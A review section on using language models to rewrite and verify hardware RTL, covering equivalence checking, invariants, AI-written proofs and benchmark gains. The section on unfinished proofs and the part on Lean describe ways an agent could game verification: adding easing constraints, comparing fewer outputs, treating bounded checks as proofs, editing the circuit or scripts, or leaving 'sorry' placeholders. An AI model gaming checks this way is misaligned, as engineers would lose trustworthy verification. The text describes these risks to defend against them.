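*RTLREX* recovered RTL from 30 gate-level netlists and proved each result equivalent to its netlist. Ordinary equivalence checking was enough for 15, six needed computer algebra, and nine needed a combination of methods. One of the harder netlists had over 91,000 gates and computed the sum of 13 products. The system built an intermediate circuit that kept most of the netlist but rearranged the final addition into recognizable adders. Because the netlist and the intermediate circuit shared most of their structure, ordinary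 checking could prove them equivalent. Algebra proved the intermediate circuit equivalent to the new RTL.

The system also uses cuts like the one in the accumulator. It proves that an internal signal in the netlist always equals an expression in the RTL, such as a × b, then replaces both with a free input and proves the rest. The language model may suggest a bad cut, but the system accepts only relations that the tools have proved and checks that the proofs together cover every output bit.

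In *FormalRTL*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used proofs to guide the writing of new circuits. Their system starts by dividing a C model into functions. For each function, a language model writes a matching RTL module, and an equivalence checker compares the two. If they differ, the language model receives a simplified counterexample and tries again, up to 20 times. The test circuits included arithmetic units for HiFloat8, an 8-bit number format for Huawei's Ascend AI chips.

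The models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, often failed at first. A 16-bit floating-point multiplier passed on the first attempt in 15% of runs, but after repairs 95% of runs ended with a proved circuit. For the hardest case, a HiFloat8 adder with registers, the success rate rose from 20% to 70%. In a test on one module, the final success rate was 95% with counterexamples and 55% without them. The circuits were correct but not very efficient. The HiFloat8 multiplier was 37% larger than an engineer's version and had an 85% longer delay.

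In *CktFormalizer*, the language model writes the proof itself. The circuits are described in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. A typical theorem states that, under given assumptions about the starting state, two circuits produce the same output at every clock tick for every sequence of inputs. In a trial on 30 small design problems, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 16 proofs when it had to write everything in one attempt and 19 when it could see after each step what remained to be proved.

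In the one-attempt results, the model completed 16 proofs, but only 15 of the 30 designs passed simulation, so at least one design with a valid proof failed its tests. The proof showed only that the design matched a formal specification the model had written itself, which may not have been what the problem asked for. The translation from Lean to SystemVerilog, which the proofs don't cover, could also have introduced an error, or the testbench could have been wrong.

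Some researchers have trained models to predict equivalence directly. *DeepRTL2* (2025) turns each piece of RTL into a list of numbers and treats two designs as equivalent if their lists are similar enough. It was right for 68.1% of the pairs in its test. *UniRTL* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reached 74.7% on a slightly reduced version of the same test by also using a graph of each design, but about 27% of the pairs it labeled equivalent were not.

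Similar code is a poor guide to whether two circuits are equivalent. The correct MAC and the faulty one with a 15-bit product differ by a single digit in the width of one wire, while an array multiplier and a Wallace tree multiplier compute the same product from very different code. Even a predictor that was right 99.9% of the time would provide no counterexample for circuits it labeled different and no proof to check for those it labeled equivalent. Predictions are more useful for choosing what a proof tool tries first, as in ReVEAL.

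### Trusting a proof that an AI wrote

Finding a proof can take a long search, but checking one usually means following a list of small steps. So it doesn't matter much whether a person, a solver or a language model found the proof, as long as a reliable program has checked each step.

SAT solvers can write down such a list. For the miter that compares (a AND b) OR (a AND c) with a AND (b OR c), it needs only four entries, starting from the assumption that the outputs differ:

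1. a must be 1. Otherwise both circuits would output 0.
2. b must be 0. Otherwise, with a = 1, both would output 1.
3. c must be 0, for the same reason.
4. With a = 1 and b = c = 0, both circuits output 0, which contradicts the assumption.

To check an entry, the checker assumes it is false and follows the direct consequences through the gates until it reaches a contradiction. It never has to guess, so it can be much simpler than the solver. If an error in the solver produced a bad list, the checker would reject it. Chen and colleagues note that formally verified checkers exist for both the SAT proofs and the algebraic proofs in their system.

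The same principle makes it safe to use solvers that nobody has examined closely. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) describes solvers that are each automatically specialized for one type of problem, such as circuit equivalence. When one of these solvers finds an input on which two circuits differ, it tests that input against the original formula. When it finds no difference, it writes a proof for a separate checker. If it can't finish either task, it returns "unknown".

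In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. Lean also lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing step, so any theorem can be made to look proved. *CktFormalizer* counted a proof as complete only if the kernel accepted it without such placeholders.

The checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that it proves the right theorem. Liew's result about multiplication is a recent example from mathematics. GPT-5.6 Sol supplied the main ideas and the core of the proof, and Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a version in Lean. Lean's kernel could check the steps, so Liew did not have to rely on either model's reasoning. But the Lean version also needed definitions of multiplier circuits and resolution proofs. Liew inspected these definitions personally and warns that they could still contain errors.

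An AI-written proof about a circuit may run to thousands of lines that nobody needs to read. The theorem it proves is much shorter, and someone should read all of it, including the reference, the outputs being compared and the assumptions. For the accumulator, the most important line would be the one that limits the weights to between −127 and 127.

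## Proving equivalence when registers or timing change

A combinational check works only if every register has a counterpart in the other design, and many useful rewrites break that match. An AI agent may move registers to even out delays, store the same information in different bits, add pipeline stages, or stop the clock to idle logic. For such changes, engineers use sequential equivalence checking, which compares the two designs' outputs from reset onward for every possible sequence of inputs.

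### Two machines side by side

The tool combines both designs into one product machine, whose state is the values held in both designs' registers. The two halves receive the same inputs, and a circuit called a miter compares their outputs on every clock cycle. The designs are equivalent if no sequence of inputs can take the product machine from reset to a state in which the outputs differ.

For example, a small counter might go through 0, 1 and 2 and signal when it reaches 2. The reference stores the count in two bits. The rewrite uses a one-hot encoding with three bits:

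```verilog
// Reference
always @(posedge clk)
  if (reset || count == 2) count <= 0;
  else                     count <= count + 1;
assign last_old = (count == 2);

// Rewrite
always @(posedge clk)
  if (reset) s <= 3'b001;
  else       s <= {s[1:0], s[2]};
assign last_new = s[2];
```

The last assignment to `s` moves each bit one place to the left and brings the top bit around to the bottom. The rewrite needs one more register bit but no adder and no comparison. After a reset, the two designs go through these states:

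| Tick | Reference | Rewrite | Old output | New output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 001 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 010 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 001 | 0 | 0 |

The five register bits have 32 possible combinations, but the product machine reaches only three of them, and a tool could visit all three. But two designs with 100 register bits each have 2^200 combinations, so larger circuits need a method that doesn't visit states one at a time.

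### Bounded checking, induction and invariants

Bounded checking makes one copy of the circuit's logic for each clock tick, connects the copies in a chain, and uses a SAT solver to determine whether the outputs can differ within, say, 30 ticks of reset. If they can, the solver returns an input sequence that shows the error. If they can't, the result covers every input sequence of that length but nothing that happens later.

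Induction has no such limit. It requires proving that the outputs agree at reset, and that if they agree on one tick, they also agree on the next. The second proof fails for the counter because the solver may start with the reference at 0 and the rewrite at 010, where both output 0. One tick later, the reference holds 1 and outputs 0, while the rewrite holds 100 and outputs 1. The real circuits never enter that starting pair of states, but assuming that the outputs agree doesn't rule it out.

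An invariant, a statement that is true in every reachable state, can exclude such pairs. For the counter, the invariant is that the two designs are always in 0/001, 1/010 or 2/100. Seufert and Scholl (2026), in *Certified Sequential Sweep Without Unrolling*, give three conditions for a proof of this kind, and the counter meets them all:

- The invariant holds at reset, because the designs start in 0/001.
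- Every tick preserves it. The pair 0/001 leads to 1/010, then to 2/100 and back to 0/001, and a reset also leads to 0/001.
- It implies that the outputs agree. They are both 0 in the first two pairs and both 1 in the third.

The outputs therefore agree forever, although no step of the proof looked more than one tick ahead.

Another remedy is k-induction, which assumes that the outputs have agreed for *k* ticks in a row and then checks the next tick. For the counter, four ticks are enough but three are not, because if the reference starts in its unused state 3 and the rewrite in 000, the outputs agree for three ticks and then differ.

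But suppose both counters also have an "enable" input and hold their values while it is off. The solver can start in 0/010, leave "enable" off throughout the window, and then turn it on. The outputs agree until then and differ one tick later, so no window is long enough to rule this case out. Ding, Bai and colleagues (2026) call this a spurious loop in *From Bounded to Unbounded RTL Proofs via Agentic Construction of Helper Assertions*. A tool can forbid repeated states, which is safe because any real error can also be reached without repeating a state, but the check takes more computation as the window grows. The three-pair invariant still works because a tick with "enable" off leaves the pair unchanged.

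Some tools look for invariants automatically. An algorithm called IC3 finds states that could lead to a difference, proves that they are unreachable within a certain number of ticks, and tries to rule out many similar states at once. Once IC3 has collected a set of facts that every tick preserves, that set is an invariant. A separate program can then check the three conditions. When Seufert and Scholl did this for their own tool's proofs, all but three checks took less than 10 seconds.

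### What a bounded result is worth

Suppose a reference design counts clock ticks in a 64-bit register, and a rewrite keeps only the lower 32 bits and outputs zeros for the rest. Their outputs match until the 32-bit counter wraps around to zero after 2^32 (about 4.29 billion) ticks, which takes 4.3 seconds on a 1 GHz chip. A simulator that runs 1,000 cycles a second would need about 50 days to reach that point, and a bounded check of 30 ticks covers only the chip's first 30 nanoseconds.

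An engineer who suspects the problem can start the simulation with the counter just below its limit. Induction covers such states automatically because the solver can start from any state. It would find the difference in one step, but the report would look just like the false alarm for the one-hot counter. An engineer would still have to check whether the circuit can reach the starting state, so dismissing a failed induction step as unrealistic is dangerous without proof that it can't.

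A bounded check is sometimes a full proof. In the one-hot example, three ticks cover every pair of states that can be reached. But for most large circuits, nobody knows how many ticks would be enough.

A tool should report bounded results separately from proofs. The checker in *Translation Validation of SystemVerilog-to-SystemC RTL Conversion by Reading the Generated C++* gives bounded results their own label and treats them as failures unless the user chooses to accept them. Ghorab and colleagues compared AI-written modules with the originals using induction with a 30-cycle window. They describe their result as bounded and warn that it may miss errors that need a longer sequence to appear, although a complete k-induction proof would hold for all time, whatever the window.

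If an automated search treated a 30-tick check that found no mismatch as a proof, it could delete the upper half of the 64-bit counter and accept the change.

### Moving registers

Retiming moves registers across logic without changing the outputs on each clock cycle. Suppose registers *a* and *b* feed an AND gate. An engineer can replace both with one register, *c*, after the gate. This saves a register and moves the gate's delay to the previous pipeline stage. The invariant between the two circuits is *c* = *a* AND *b*.

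The checker also needs the registers' starting values. The new register *c* must start with the AND of the old registers' starting values. Moves in the opposite direction aren't always possible. For instance, two registers that store the same signal can't become a single register if one starts at 0 and the other at 1.

If retiming is the only change, a tool can often work out which registers moved, or push the registers in both designs as far forward as possible so that they line up. Checking a proposed invariant is then about as hard as checking combinational equivalence. Sequential equivalence in general belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe are much harder.

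Seufert and Scholl's tool proved equivalence for all 21 of their test circuits when retiming was the only change. One of these, a bus bridge, took less than three minutes. After a synthesis program had also rearranged the bridge's logic, none of the tools they tried finished within the time and memory limits. An AI agent that moves registers and simplifies logic in a single edit can create the same problem. It would be better to save the two changes as separate versions so that the checker can handle them one at a time.

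Engineers often retime a circuit late in a project, when one pipeline stage turns out to be too slow. *RTL2RTL Formal Equivalence* (KiranKumar, Gupta and Bindumadhava, 2014) describes how Intel used sequential checks for such fixes in its graphics chips. It also reports that timing fixes introduce a fair number of bugs.

### Stopping the clock

The simplest kind of clock gating stops a register's clock only when the register would have kept its value anyway. The registers still match one to one, so a combinational check may be enough.

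Other rewrites stop the clock when nothing uses the register's value. Suppose a circuit stores incoming data along with a valid bit, and outputs the data when the bit is on and zero otherwise. The reference loads the data register on every tick, while the rewrite loads it only when new data arrives:

```verilog
data <= in;                  // Reference
if (in_valid) data <= in;    // Rewrite
```

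The two data registers can hold different values while no data is arriving, so a register-by-register comparison would fail even though the outputs always agree. The proof needs the conditional invariant that the valid bits are always equal and that the data registers are equal whenever the valid bits are on. A tool that searches only for signals that are always equal would miss this invariant.

Intel's engineers used proofs to compare two copies of a design, one with clock gating enabled and one with it disabled. The usual alternative was to run the existing tests on both, which relies on the tests covering every situation in which the clock stops. KiranKumar and colleagues report that some of the proofs needed realistic constraints on the inputs, so those proofs hold only for inputs that meet the constraints.

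### Changing the latency

The tool checks a rewrite that adds pipeline stages by delaying the reference's outputs by the agreed number of ticks, *L*, before comparing them with the rewrite's outputs. If data flows straight through the pipeline, the proof may need no invariant. The translation checker described above can start a pipelined circuit in any state, with reset off, and prove that each output equals the reference function of the inputs *L* ticks earlier. This works because whatever the registers held at the start has left the pipeline after *L* ticks.

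Proofs are harder for pipelines that can pause, because their delay varies. The invariant has to record how many items are in the pipeline and which result belongs to which input, and often no register holds this information. Ding and colleagues let AI agents add bookkeeping registers that exist only in the proof. For part of a network card, these registers counted the requests at each stage and recorded their identification numbers. The checking system rejects any added code that could influence the circuit.

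Extra registers can slow a proof even when they do nothing complicated, because they add unreachable states that the tool has to rule out. In one of Seufert and Scholl's tests, the open-source tool rIC3 needed 27 seconds of computing time to check a retimed USB circuit. When the researchers put three registers in front of each input before retiming, it needed 3,074 seconds.

### When the proof does not finish

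An inconclusive result doesn't show that a rewrite is wrong, and running the tool longer may not settle the question. Ding and colleagues gave a leading commercial tool ten sets of properties from Nvidia's production designs. The tool completed none in 12 hours and showed no progress even after 30. With additional invariants written by AI agents, it proved every set in 1.6 to 21 minutes. The sets covered properties such as correct ordering and freedom from deadlock, not equivalence. The method should carry over to equivalence to some extent, because equivalence is also a property of this kind, namely that the outputs of the product machine never differ.

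A team with an inconclusive result has four main options, and AI agents can help with all of them:

| Response | What an agent can do | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Split the rewrite into smaller steps | Write the intermediate versions | Prove each version equivalent to the next |
| Supply invariants | Propose them and revise those that fail | Prove every one, with no added assumptions |
| Narrow the change | Restore the original code where the proof is stuck | Repeat the equivalence check on what remains |
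| Reject the rewrite | Stop after a fixed number of attempts | Confirm that the original code is back in place |

#### Splitting the rewrite

As with arithmetic circuits, engineers can prove that a rewrite is equivalent to the original through a chain of intermediate versions. These can be large and slow because nobody will manufacture them. An agent could change the encoding of a counter in one version and simplify the surrounding logic in a later one. A script should confirm that the chain starts with the reference and ends with the exact code the team plans to use. If the steps change the latency, those changes add up, and if they rely on constraints, the final result holds only when all the constraints do.

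Engineers can also split a design by block. KiranKumar and colleagues recommend proving the largest blocks separately and then leaving their contents out of the proof for the whole design. They warn against leaving out a block that the change might affect. Intel saved time by comparing new arithmetic circuits with the last version it had proved, and by dividing the operations into groups. The comparison took under an hour on one machine, while proving every operation from scratch had taken three to five days.

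#### Supplying invariants

Finding invariants by hand can take experienced engineers months, so this is probably where AI agents can help most. In *Large Lemma Miners*, Peled, Kroening and colleagues (2025) asked six language models to suggest invariants for 109 small and medium-sized verification tasks. When the models could revise their answers after feedback, at least one model solved 98 tasks. Some tasks also appeared as worked examples in the prompts. Excluding these tasks and their close variants, the success rate was 84%.

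The models proposed about 50,000 invariants in these runs. Roughly a quarter were unusable, either because they failed within 30 ticks or because the tool could not read them. These errors only wasted time, because the tool had to prove every invariant it relied on.

Three of the tasks were to determine whether two versions of a queue were equivalent. The best AI runs solved the two simplest in 97 and 195 seconds, while two commercial tools found no proof within an hour. But rIC3, another conventional tool, solved them in 0.04 and 0.15 seconds without AI, so it makes sense to try a different conventional tool before turning to an agent.

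Agents do better on large designs if they receive the right feedback. Peled and colleagues found that models did worse when they were sent counterexamples, possibly because the messages became too long. *CIll* (2026) describes a system that sends counterexamples but uses IC3 to fill in missing details, which leaves the model less to do. Ding and colleagues search for spurious loops and show those to the agent first, because a longer window can't remove them. On tasks that their system solved and CIll did not, the agent received about 50,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of loops per run, instead of about 603,000 tokens of ordinary counterexamples.

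With GPT-6.1-sol, the system proved 80.5% of the properties in a family of designs, on average across 13 families. The same model proved 36.4% as an ordinary coding agent and 25.3% with CIll, while the commercial tool alone proved 3.2%. The system took an average of 88 minutes per task, but the finished proofs are quick to repeat after later changes to the design.

Invariants in these proofs often depend on one another. A proof may use A to prove B and B to prove A, as long as both hold at reset and the proof assumes them on one tick only to prove them on the next. If an invariant is unproved, so is anything that depends on it. Ding and colleagues therefore count a property as proved only if the tool has proved every invariant it depends on. Their final check takes only the agent's file of invariants and bookkeeping code, confirms that the file adds no assumptions, and attaches it to a fresh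 copy of the design, so the agent can't make the proof easier by editing the circuit or the scripts.

The same precautions would suit equivalence checks. An agent trying to finish a proof could add a constraint that makes the proof easier, compare fewer outputs, or accept a result that covers only a limited number of clock cycles. Engineers should prevent the agent from changing those settings.

#### Narrowing or rejecting the change

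Some parts of a rewrite may produce most of the savings, while others cause most of the difficulty in the proof. *AUTOGATE* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a clock-gating system that works on one module at a time. In one part of an Nvidia accelerator design, it selected only 7 of 43 modules for changes. It formally checks each new version and keeps the original module unless a new version both passes and saves power. After merging the accepted changes, it runs another check on the larger block that contains them.

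The system in *LLM-Assisted Verilog Code Refinement for Efficient RTL Clock Gating* discards an agent's changes after ten unsuccessful submissions. The same study rejected some rewrites by a commercial power-saving tool because it could not verify that they were equivalent, so some of the rejected rewrites may have been correct.

Rejecting a correct rewrite only loses its savings, because the reference design already works. If the rewrite would save a few percent, an unfinished proof is therefore usually a good enough reason to keep the old version. A team building a new circuit can't always be so strict, because it may need the circuit even if some proofs remain unfinished.

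For some changes, designers can compromise by adding a "chicken bit", a switch that lets software turn off a feature in the finished chip if it causes trouble. KiranKumar and colleagues recommend proving that the new design with the feature turned off is equivalent to the old one, because the switch can introduce errors. A chicken bit works well for clock gating, where it only has to keep the clock running. It makes little sense when replacing a multiplier with a smaller one, because the chip would have to contain the old multiplier as well.

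## How often AI rewrites are correct, and what they gain

An equivalence checker can reject a faulty rewrite, but searching for rewrites is worthwhile only if enough of them pass and those that pass improve the chip. Researchers have measured the pass rate and the improvement in several projects, using different circuits, checks and definitions of success.

### How many attempts succeed

The most recent models appear in *AIChipBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that design AI accelerators. In its optimization track, four models each made 384 attempts to improve a working design. Of the 1,536 attempts, 965 (63%) kept the design correct, and 569 (37%) also improved it enough to count as a success.

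| Model | Successful attempts out of 384 |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 184 (48%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 151 (39%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 123 (32%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 111 (29%) |

About four in ten of the correct rewrites gained too little or nothing. The benchmark measured each correct design after physical design, using three layouts with different random seeds. This is a stricter test than measuring after synthesis, where most projects stop.

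Fable 5.1, the best optimizer, came last in a separate correctness track, with 48% of its attempts accepted. GPT-5.6 Sol came first with 61%. About 26% of the attempts in that track ended when the agent reached a limit without submitting anything, so many of the failures were unfinished work rather than wrong circuits. The same may be true of some failures in the optimization track.

Older models had similar success rates on much easier tasks. *A New Benchmark for the Appropriate Evaluation of RTL Code Optimization* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced RTL-OPT, a set of 36 mostly small circuits. Hardware engineers wrote two versions of each circuit, one that works but wastes resources and an optimized one. Four language models tried to improve the wasteful versions. An equivalence checker tested the results, with additional simulation for rewrites that changed the timing.

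GPT-4o-mini's rewrites were correct in 75% of the tasks, Gemini 2.5's and DeepSeek V3's in 69%, and DeepSeek R1's in 61%. DeepSeek R1 made the most functional errors, but it improved on the starting version in 42% of the tasks, compared with only 19% for GPT-4o-mini. It also improved on the engineers' version in 14% of the tasks.

*LongRTL* (Ye, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to optimize 18 designs and ended with a correct version of every one. The system divides a long design into parts that resemble known circuits, rewrites each part separately and puts them back together. On the 14 single-module designs, GPT-4o alone succeeded on six and RTLRewriter, an earlier optimization system, on seven. All of their successes were on designs of 200 lines or fewer.

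LongRTL's 100% figure covers only its final circuits. When a check fails, LongRTL tries again with a revised prompt, so the figure doesn't show how many proposals were wrong. Other optimizers keep the original circuit when nothing better passes, which also guarantees a high rate of correct final circuits if the check is reliable. *ARES* (Cuyckens, Jivanescu and colleagues, 2026) reports that even a productive run of its optimizer rejects most candidates, although many of those are correct but save nothing.

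A check can also be inconclusive. In Bhadra's benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 did best of seven models at changing existing circuits, meeting five of eight objectives. The equivalence checker timed out on both of the model's attempts to speed up a circuit. The benchmark stops at that point, so nobody measured whether the two rewrites were fast enough.

### What goes wrong

Lu and colleagues inspected 40 rewrites that had valid syntax but failed the functional checks. They describe three kinds of error without giving the number of each:

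- **Wrong conditions.** The rewrite simplifies control logic and gets a case wrong, for example in a comparator.
- **Changed latency.** The rewrite adds pipeline stages to a circuit that has to respond on a particular clock tick.
- **Stale data.** The rewrite uses one register for two purposes, and part of the circuit reads an old value.

Simplifying a comparator can make it wrong for some inputs. A circuit can test whether *a* is greater than *b* by computing *b* − *a* and checking whether the result is negative. For signed 8-bit numbers, the difference needs nine bits. If the rewrite keeps only eight, then for *a* = 127 and *b* = −2 the difference of −129 wraps around to 127, and the circuit reports that *a* is not greater. This happens for exactly a quarter of all input pairs, so even a short random test would find it. The 15-bit product in the small MAC is also one bit too narrow, but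 it fails for only one pair in 65,536, so the same kind of error can be much harder to find.

Resets can break in a similar way. Suppose a rewrite saves power by stopping the MAC's clock whenever no new product arrives. The MAC sets its total to zero on a clock edge, so a "clear" signal during an idle tick would have no effect, and the next sum would start from the old total. Lu and colleagues don't list resets or bit widths as separate error types, so readers can't tell from their sample how common these errors are.

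Dividing a long design creates more opportunities for mistakes. When Ye and colleagues split designs at random instead of at natural boundaries, the share of correct results fell by 44 percentage points, or eight of the 18 designs. When they joined the optimized parts without their usual guidance on how the parts fit together, the share fell by 11 points, or two designs. The errors included broken control paths, broken data paths, and mismatched inputs and outputs.

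RTL-OPT's tasks also include a MAC, which all three models with published results for individual circuits rewrote incorrectly. DeepSeek R1's faulty version used 12% less area and 9% less power than the starting circuit, so an optimizer without a correctness check would have recorded it as an improvement.

### How much the correct rewrites gain

*LLM-Assisted Verilog Code Refinement for Efficient RTL Clock Gating* reports an average power reduction of 23.6% on five open designs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 first wrote an idle, a typical and a peak workload for each design. Four agents then each applied one clock-gating technique and found an acceptable improvement in all 15 combinations of design and workload. A commercial power-saving tool reduced power by 4.1% on average, and a single agent without instructions on the techniques reduced it by 8.6%.

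The single agent decided it could not improve a processor's cycle counter, because the value changes on every tick. The specialized agents split the counter in two. In an 8-bit counter, for example, the upper four bits change only when the lower four are all 1, so the clock for the upper bits can stop for 15 of every 16 ticks.

The savings varied widely around the average. Power fell by about 44% in an AES encryption circuit but by only about 4% in a RISC-V processor core. In the original encryption circuit, the synthesis tool could stop the clock for only 25% of the registers, compared with 97% in the processor core. Accelerator designers usually pay close attention to power, so the processor's 4% is probably a better guide to the savings they could expect.

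Other projects try to make circuits faster. They mostly measure timing by slack, the time between a signal's arrival and its deadline. Worst negative slack is the largest amount by which any signal misses its deadline, and total negative slack is the sum of the misses at every point where a signal arrives late. *Dr. RTL* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used several agents to find and rewrite slow paths in 20 designs. Compared with a commercial synthesis tool's results on the original code, the rewrites reduced worst negative slack by 21%, total negative slack by 17% and area by 6% on average.

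In *Meta-RTL*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran Dr. RTL on the same designs, using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the language model and accepting only rewrites that passed a sequential equivalence check. Dr. RTL improved 19 of the 20 designs. On the last one, the control unit of an AES circuit, it tried 50 candidates and found nothing better than the original. But when Cuyckens and colleagues ran Dr. RTL on the same control unit, it reduced the product of area, power and delay by 23%. The two tests used different clock targets and scoring rules, so a result like this depends heavily on the test setup.

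Xiong and colleagues' own system, Meta-RTL, did find an improvement. It first re-encoded the controller's states, which shortened the slowest path but increased the area by 14%. Meta-RTL kept this version anyway and later used a two-bit prefix shared by four states to replace several pieces of decoding logic with one. The resulting circuit was 8% smaller than the original and also faster.

Cuyckens and colleagues ran the test closest to an accelerator's main arithmetic. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write a multiply-accumulate unit for microscaling formats, in which a block of small numbers shares one scale, and then had GPT-5.5 optimize it. The product of area, power and delay fell from 174.8 to an average of 49.3 over six runs. A published version that engineers had optimized by hand had a lower product, 36.9, and the same optimizer reduced it by 36%, to 23.6.

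The 36% reduction is in a product of three quantities, so if all three fell equally, each fell by about 14%. The results also varied greatly from run to run. The best run on the AI-written MAC ended at 22.3 and the worst at 109.9, so an engineer who ran the optimizer only once could easily get a poor result.

*EvolVE* (Hsin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used DeepSeek R1 on six circuits, most of them from a Taiwanese design contest. It reports that the product of power, delay and area improved by 17% on average and by 66% for the best circuit, which builds Huffman codes for data compression. The abstract calls these figures reductions, but the paper's chart plots improvement as a ratio to the original design. If the figures are ratios, the product fell by about 15% on average and 40% at best. One circuit, which describes the texture of an image, did not improve.

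For a grid of MACs like the one in a TPU, EvolVE reduced the time for a matrix multiplication from 362 clock cycles to 320. After a longer search, it changed how data flows through the grid and made a larger reduction, from 1,280 nanoseconds to 776. An ordinary check for identical outputs on every cycle would reject both changes because the results arrive earlier. When Xiong and colleagues later required sequential equivalence on the matrix and Huffman circuits, the best weighted gains in timing and area were only 8% and 6%. The two projects measured different things, but their results suggest that some of the largest savings require changing when results arrive, which makes them harder to verify.

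The table compares the main projects. All measurements come from Design Compiler, a widely used commercial synthesis tool, in some cases followed by further design steps.

| Project | Model | Correctness check | Improved designs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock-gating study | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Sequential equivalence | 5 of 5 | 23.6% less power on average |
| Xiong and colleagues' rerun of Dr. RTL | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Sequential equivalence | 19 of 20 | 19% weighted gain in timing and area |
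| Cuyckens and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 | Random tests and sequential equivalence | 3 of 3 | 18–34% lower product of area, power and delay |
| Ye and colleagues | GPT-4o | Simulation and combinational equivalence | 18 of 18 | 28% less delay, 27% less area and 24% less power on single-module designs |
| Hsin and colleagues | DeepSeek R1 | Tests only | 4 of 6 | 17% average improvement in the product |
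| Lu and colleagues | DeepSeek R1 | Equivalence, plus tests if timing changed | 15 of 36 | Varies by circuit |

### Savings that synthesis would have found anyway

How much a rewrite gains depends on what the synthesis tool would have done with the original code. RTLRewriter, which Xufeng Yao and colleagues published in 2024, was an early system for optimizing RTL with language models. SymRTLO, from 2025, combined a language model with fixed rules for transforming code. Both used circuit pairs that the RTLRewriter team had released, each a wasteful and an optimized version of the same circuit.

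Lu and colleagues tested these pairs again. In one pair, the wasteful version computes a sum, adds zero to it, separately multiplies the sum by one, and adds the two results. The optimized version multiplies the sum by two. An engineer would be unlikely to write the wasteful version, and Design Compiler produced equally good circuits from both.

Design Compiler has a standard mode and a more thorough one. The table shows how many "optimized" versions were better than the originals with each tool, at a clock period of one nanosecond.

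| Circuits | Yosys (open source) | Design Compiler, standard | Design Compiler, thorough |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTLRewriter collection, optimized by engineers (43) | 24 | 16 | 13 |
| Part of the collection used for SymRTLO (13) | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Rewrites by RTLRewriter's model (12) | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Rewrites by GPT-4 (13) | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| RTL-OPT, optimized by engineers (36) | 33 | 30 | 35 |

The numbers in the Yosys column are high partly because the tool is weaker and partly because Lu and colleagues counted only the cells in the circuit when using it. For Design Compiler, they also compared area, power and timing, which gave a rewrite more ways to fall short. The two Design Compiler columns use the same measures, but many gains still disappeared in the thorough mode. In the RTLRewriter collection, the number of pairs with no difference rose from 13 to 21.

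A rewrite that synthesis would have found anyway saves nothing on the finished chip, and the team still has to verify it. This was probably the case with the bits that AlphaEvolve removed from a TPU circuit. Other rewrites make the circuit worse, as happened with eight of the 43 optimized versions in the thorough mode. One possible reason is that a synthesis tool recognizes a plain `a * b` and can choose a good multiplier for it, but may not recognize the same multiplication after a rewrite splits it into smaller steps.

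The RTL-OPT row shows that savings can remain after strong synthesis. One wasteful circuit in that set multiplies a 4-bit number by 3 and adds 10. The number has only 16 possible values, so the engineers replaced the arithmetic with a list of the 16 results, which reduced area by 14% and power by 12%. Design Compiler didn't make this change by itself.

A team can find out whether a rewrite is useful by synthesizing the old and new code with the tool and settings it will use for the chip, but this can be slow during a search. Hsin and colleagues guided their search with Yosys and an open-source simulator, which were more than 30 times as fast as the commercial tools, and then measured the results with Design Compiler. This compromise is reasonable, but the search may spend much of its time on changes that Design Compiler would have made anyway, and may discard some that improve the circuit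 only when Design Compiler synthesizes it.

### When one measure improves and another gets worse

An optimizer can make a circuit worse in any respect that its score leaves out. Hsin and colleagues scored candidates by area multiplied by computing time, assuming that a smaller circuit would usually also need less power. For an image-processing circuit, the search reduced area by 6% and left the time unchanged, so the score improved. But power rose from 0.45 to 0.50 milliwatts, so the product of area, time and power rose by about 4%.

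A score that includes a quantity can still give it little weight. Xiong and colleagues used a scoring rule from Dr. RTL, which adds up the relative gains like this:

score = 0.50 × gain in worst slack + 0.35 × gain in total slack + 0.15 × gain in area

The rule subtracts a further 0.50 if the area grows by more than 10%, and it ignores power. On a circuit for LSTM, a type of neural network, Meta-RTL's version scored 0.60 and Dr. RTL's scored 0.55. But Meta-RTL's version was 37% larger and, at the shortest clock periods the results imply, would run only about 19% faster. A chip filled with copies of it would therefore do about 13% less work than a chip of the same area filled with copies of Dr. RTL's. An accelerator designer would probably prefer Dr. RTL's version despite its lower score.

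Percentage improvements in slack can also overstate how much a circuit's delay fell. The clock target in this test was 0.1 nanoseconds (10 GHz), which none of the circuits could reach. The original AES control unit missed it by 0.38 nanoseconds, so its slowest path took about 0.48 nanoseconds. Meta-RTL's final version missed it by 0.17 nanoseconds, so its slowest path took about 0.27. This is a 55% improvement in slack but a 44% reduction in delay.

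Such an extreme target also changes the circuits, because synthesis tools add area and power to gain speed. When Lu and colleagues tightened the clock from 1 to 0.1 nanoseconds, still using the thorough mode, the number of RTL-OPT's engineer-optimized circuits that were clearly better fell from 35 to 24. The other 12 improved in some ways and worsened in others.

Power savings depend on how busy the chip is. In the clock-gating study, a controller for SD memory cards that the agents had optimized for idle periods used 16% less power when idle, but only 3% less at peak load. The encryption circuit optimized for idle periods used 59% less when idle and 18% less at peak. Data-center accelerators are ideally busy most of the time, so the peak figures are more relevant to them.

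### Small circuits, older models and loose checks

Apart from *AIChipBench*, these projects mostly used small public designs, such as encryption circuits, serial ports and simple processors. The largest design in the clock-gating study had about 15,000 logic cells. Fang and colleagues criticize earlier work for testing on small designs that researchers had deliberately made worse. Public designs are also a problem because a language model may have seen a better version of the same circuit in its training data.

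The manufacturing technology in these tests is also many generations older than a modern accelerator's. Dr. RTL's rerun, *ARES* and RTL-OPT all used the same free library of standard cells for a 45-nanometer process. *Mind the Delta* (2026), which proposes a way to choose among candidate rewrites, lists its reliance on this library and on Design Compiler among its limitations. On newer processes, wires account for more of the delay, and an estimate made before layout can miss much of that delay.

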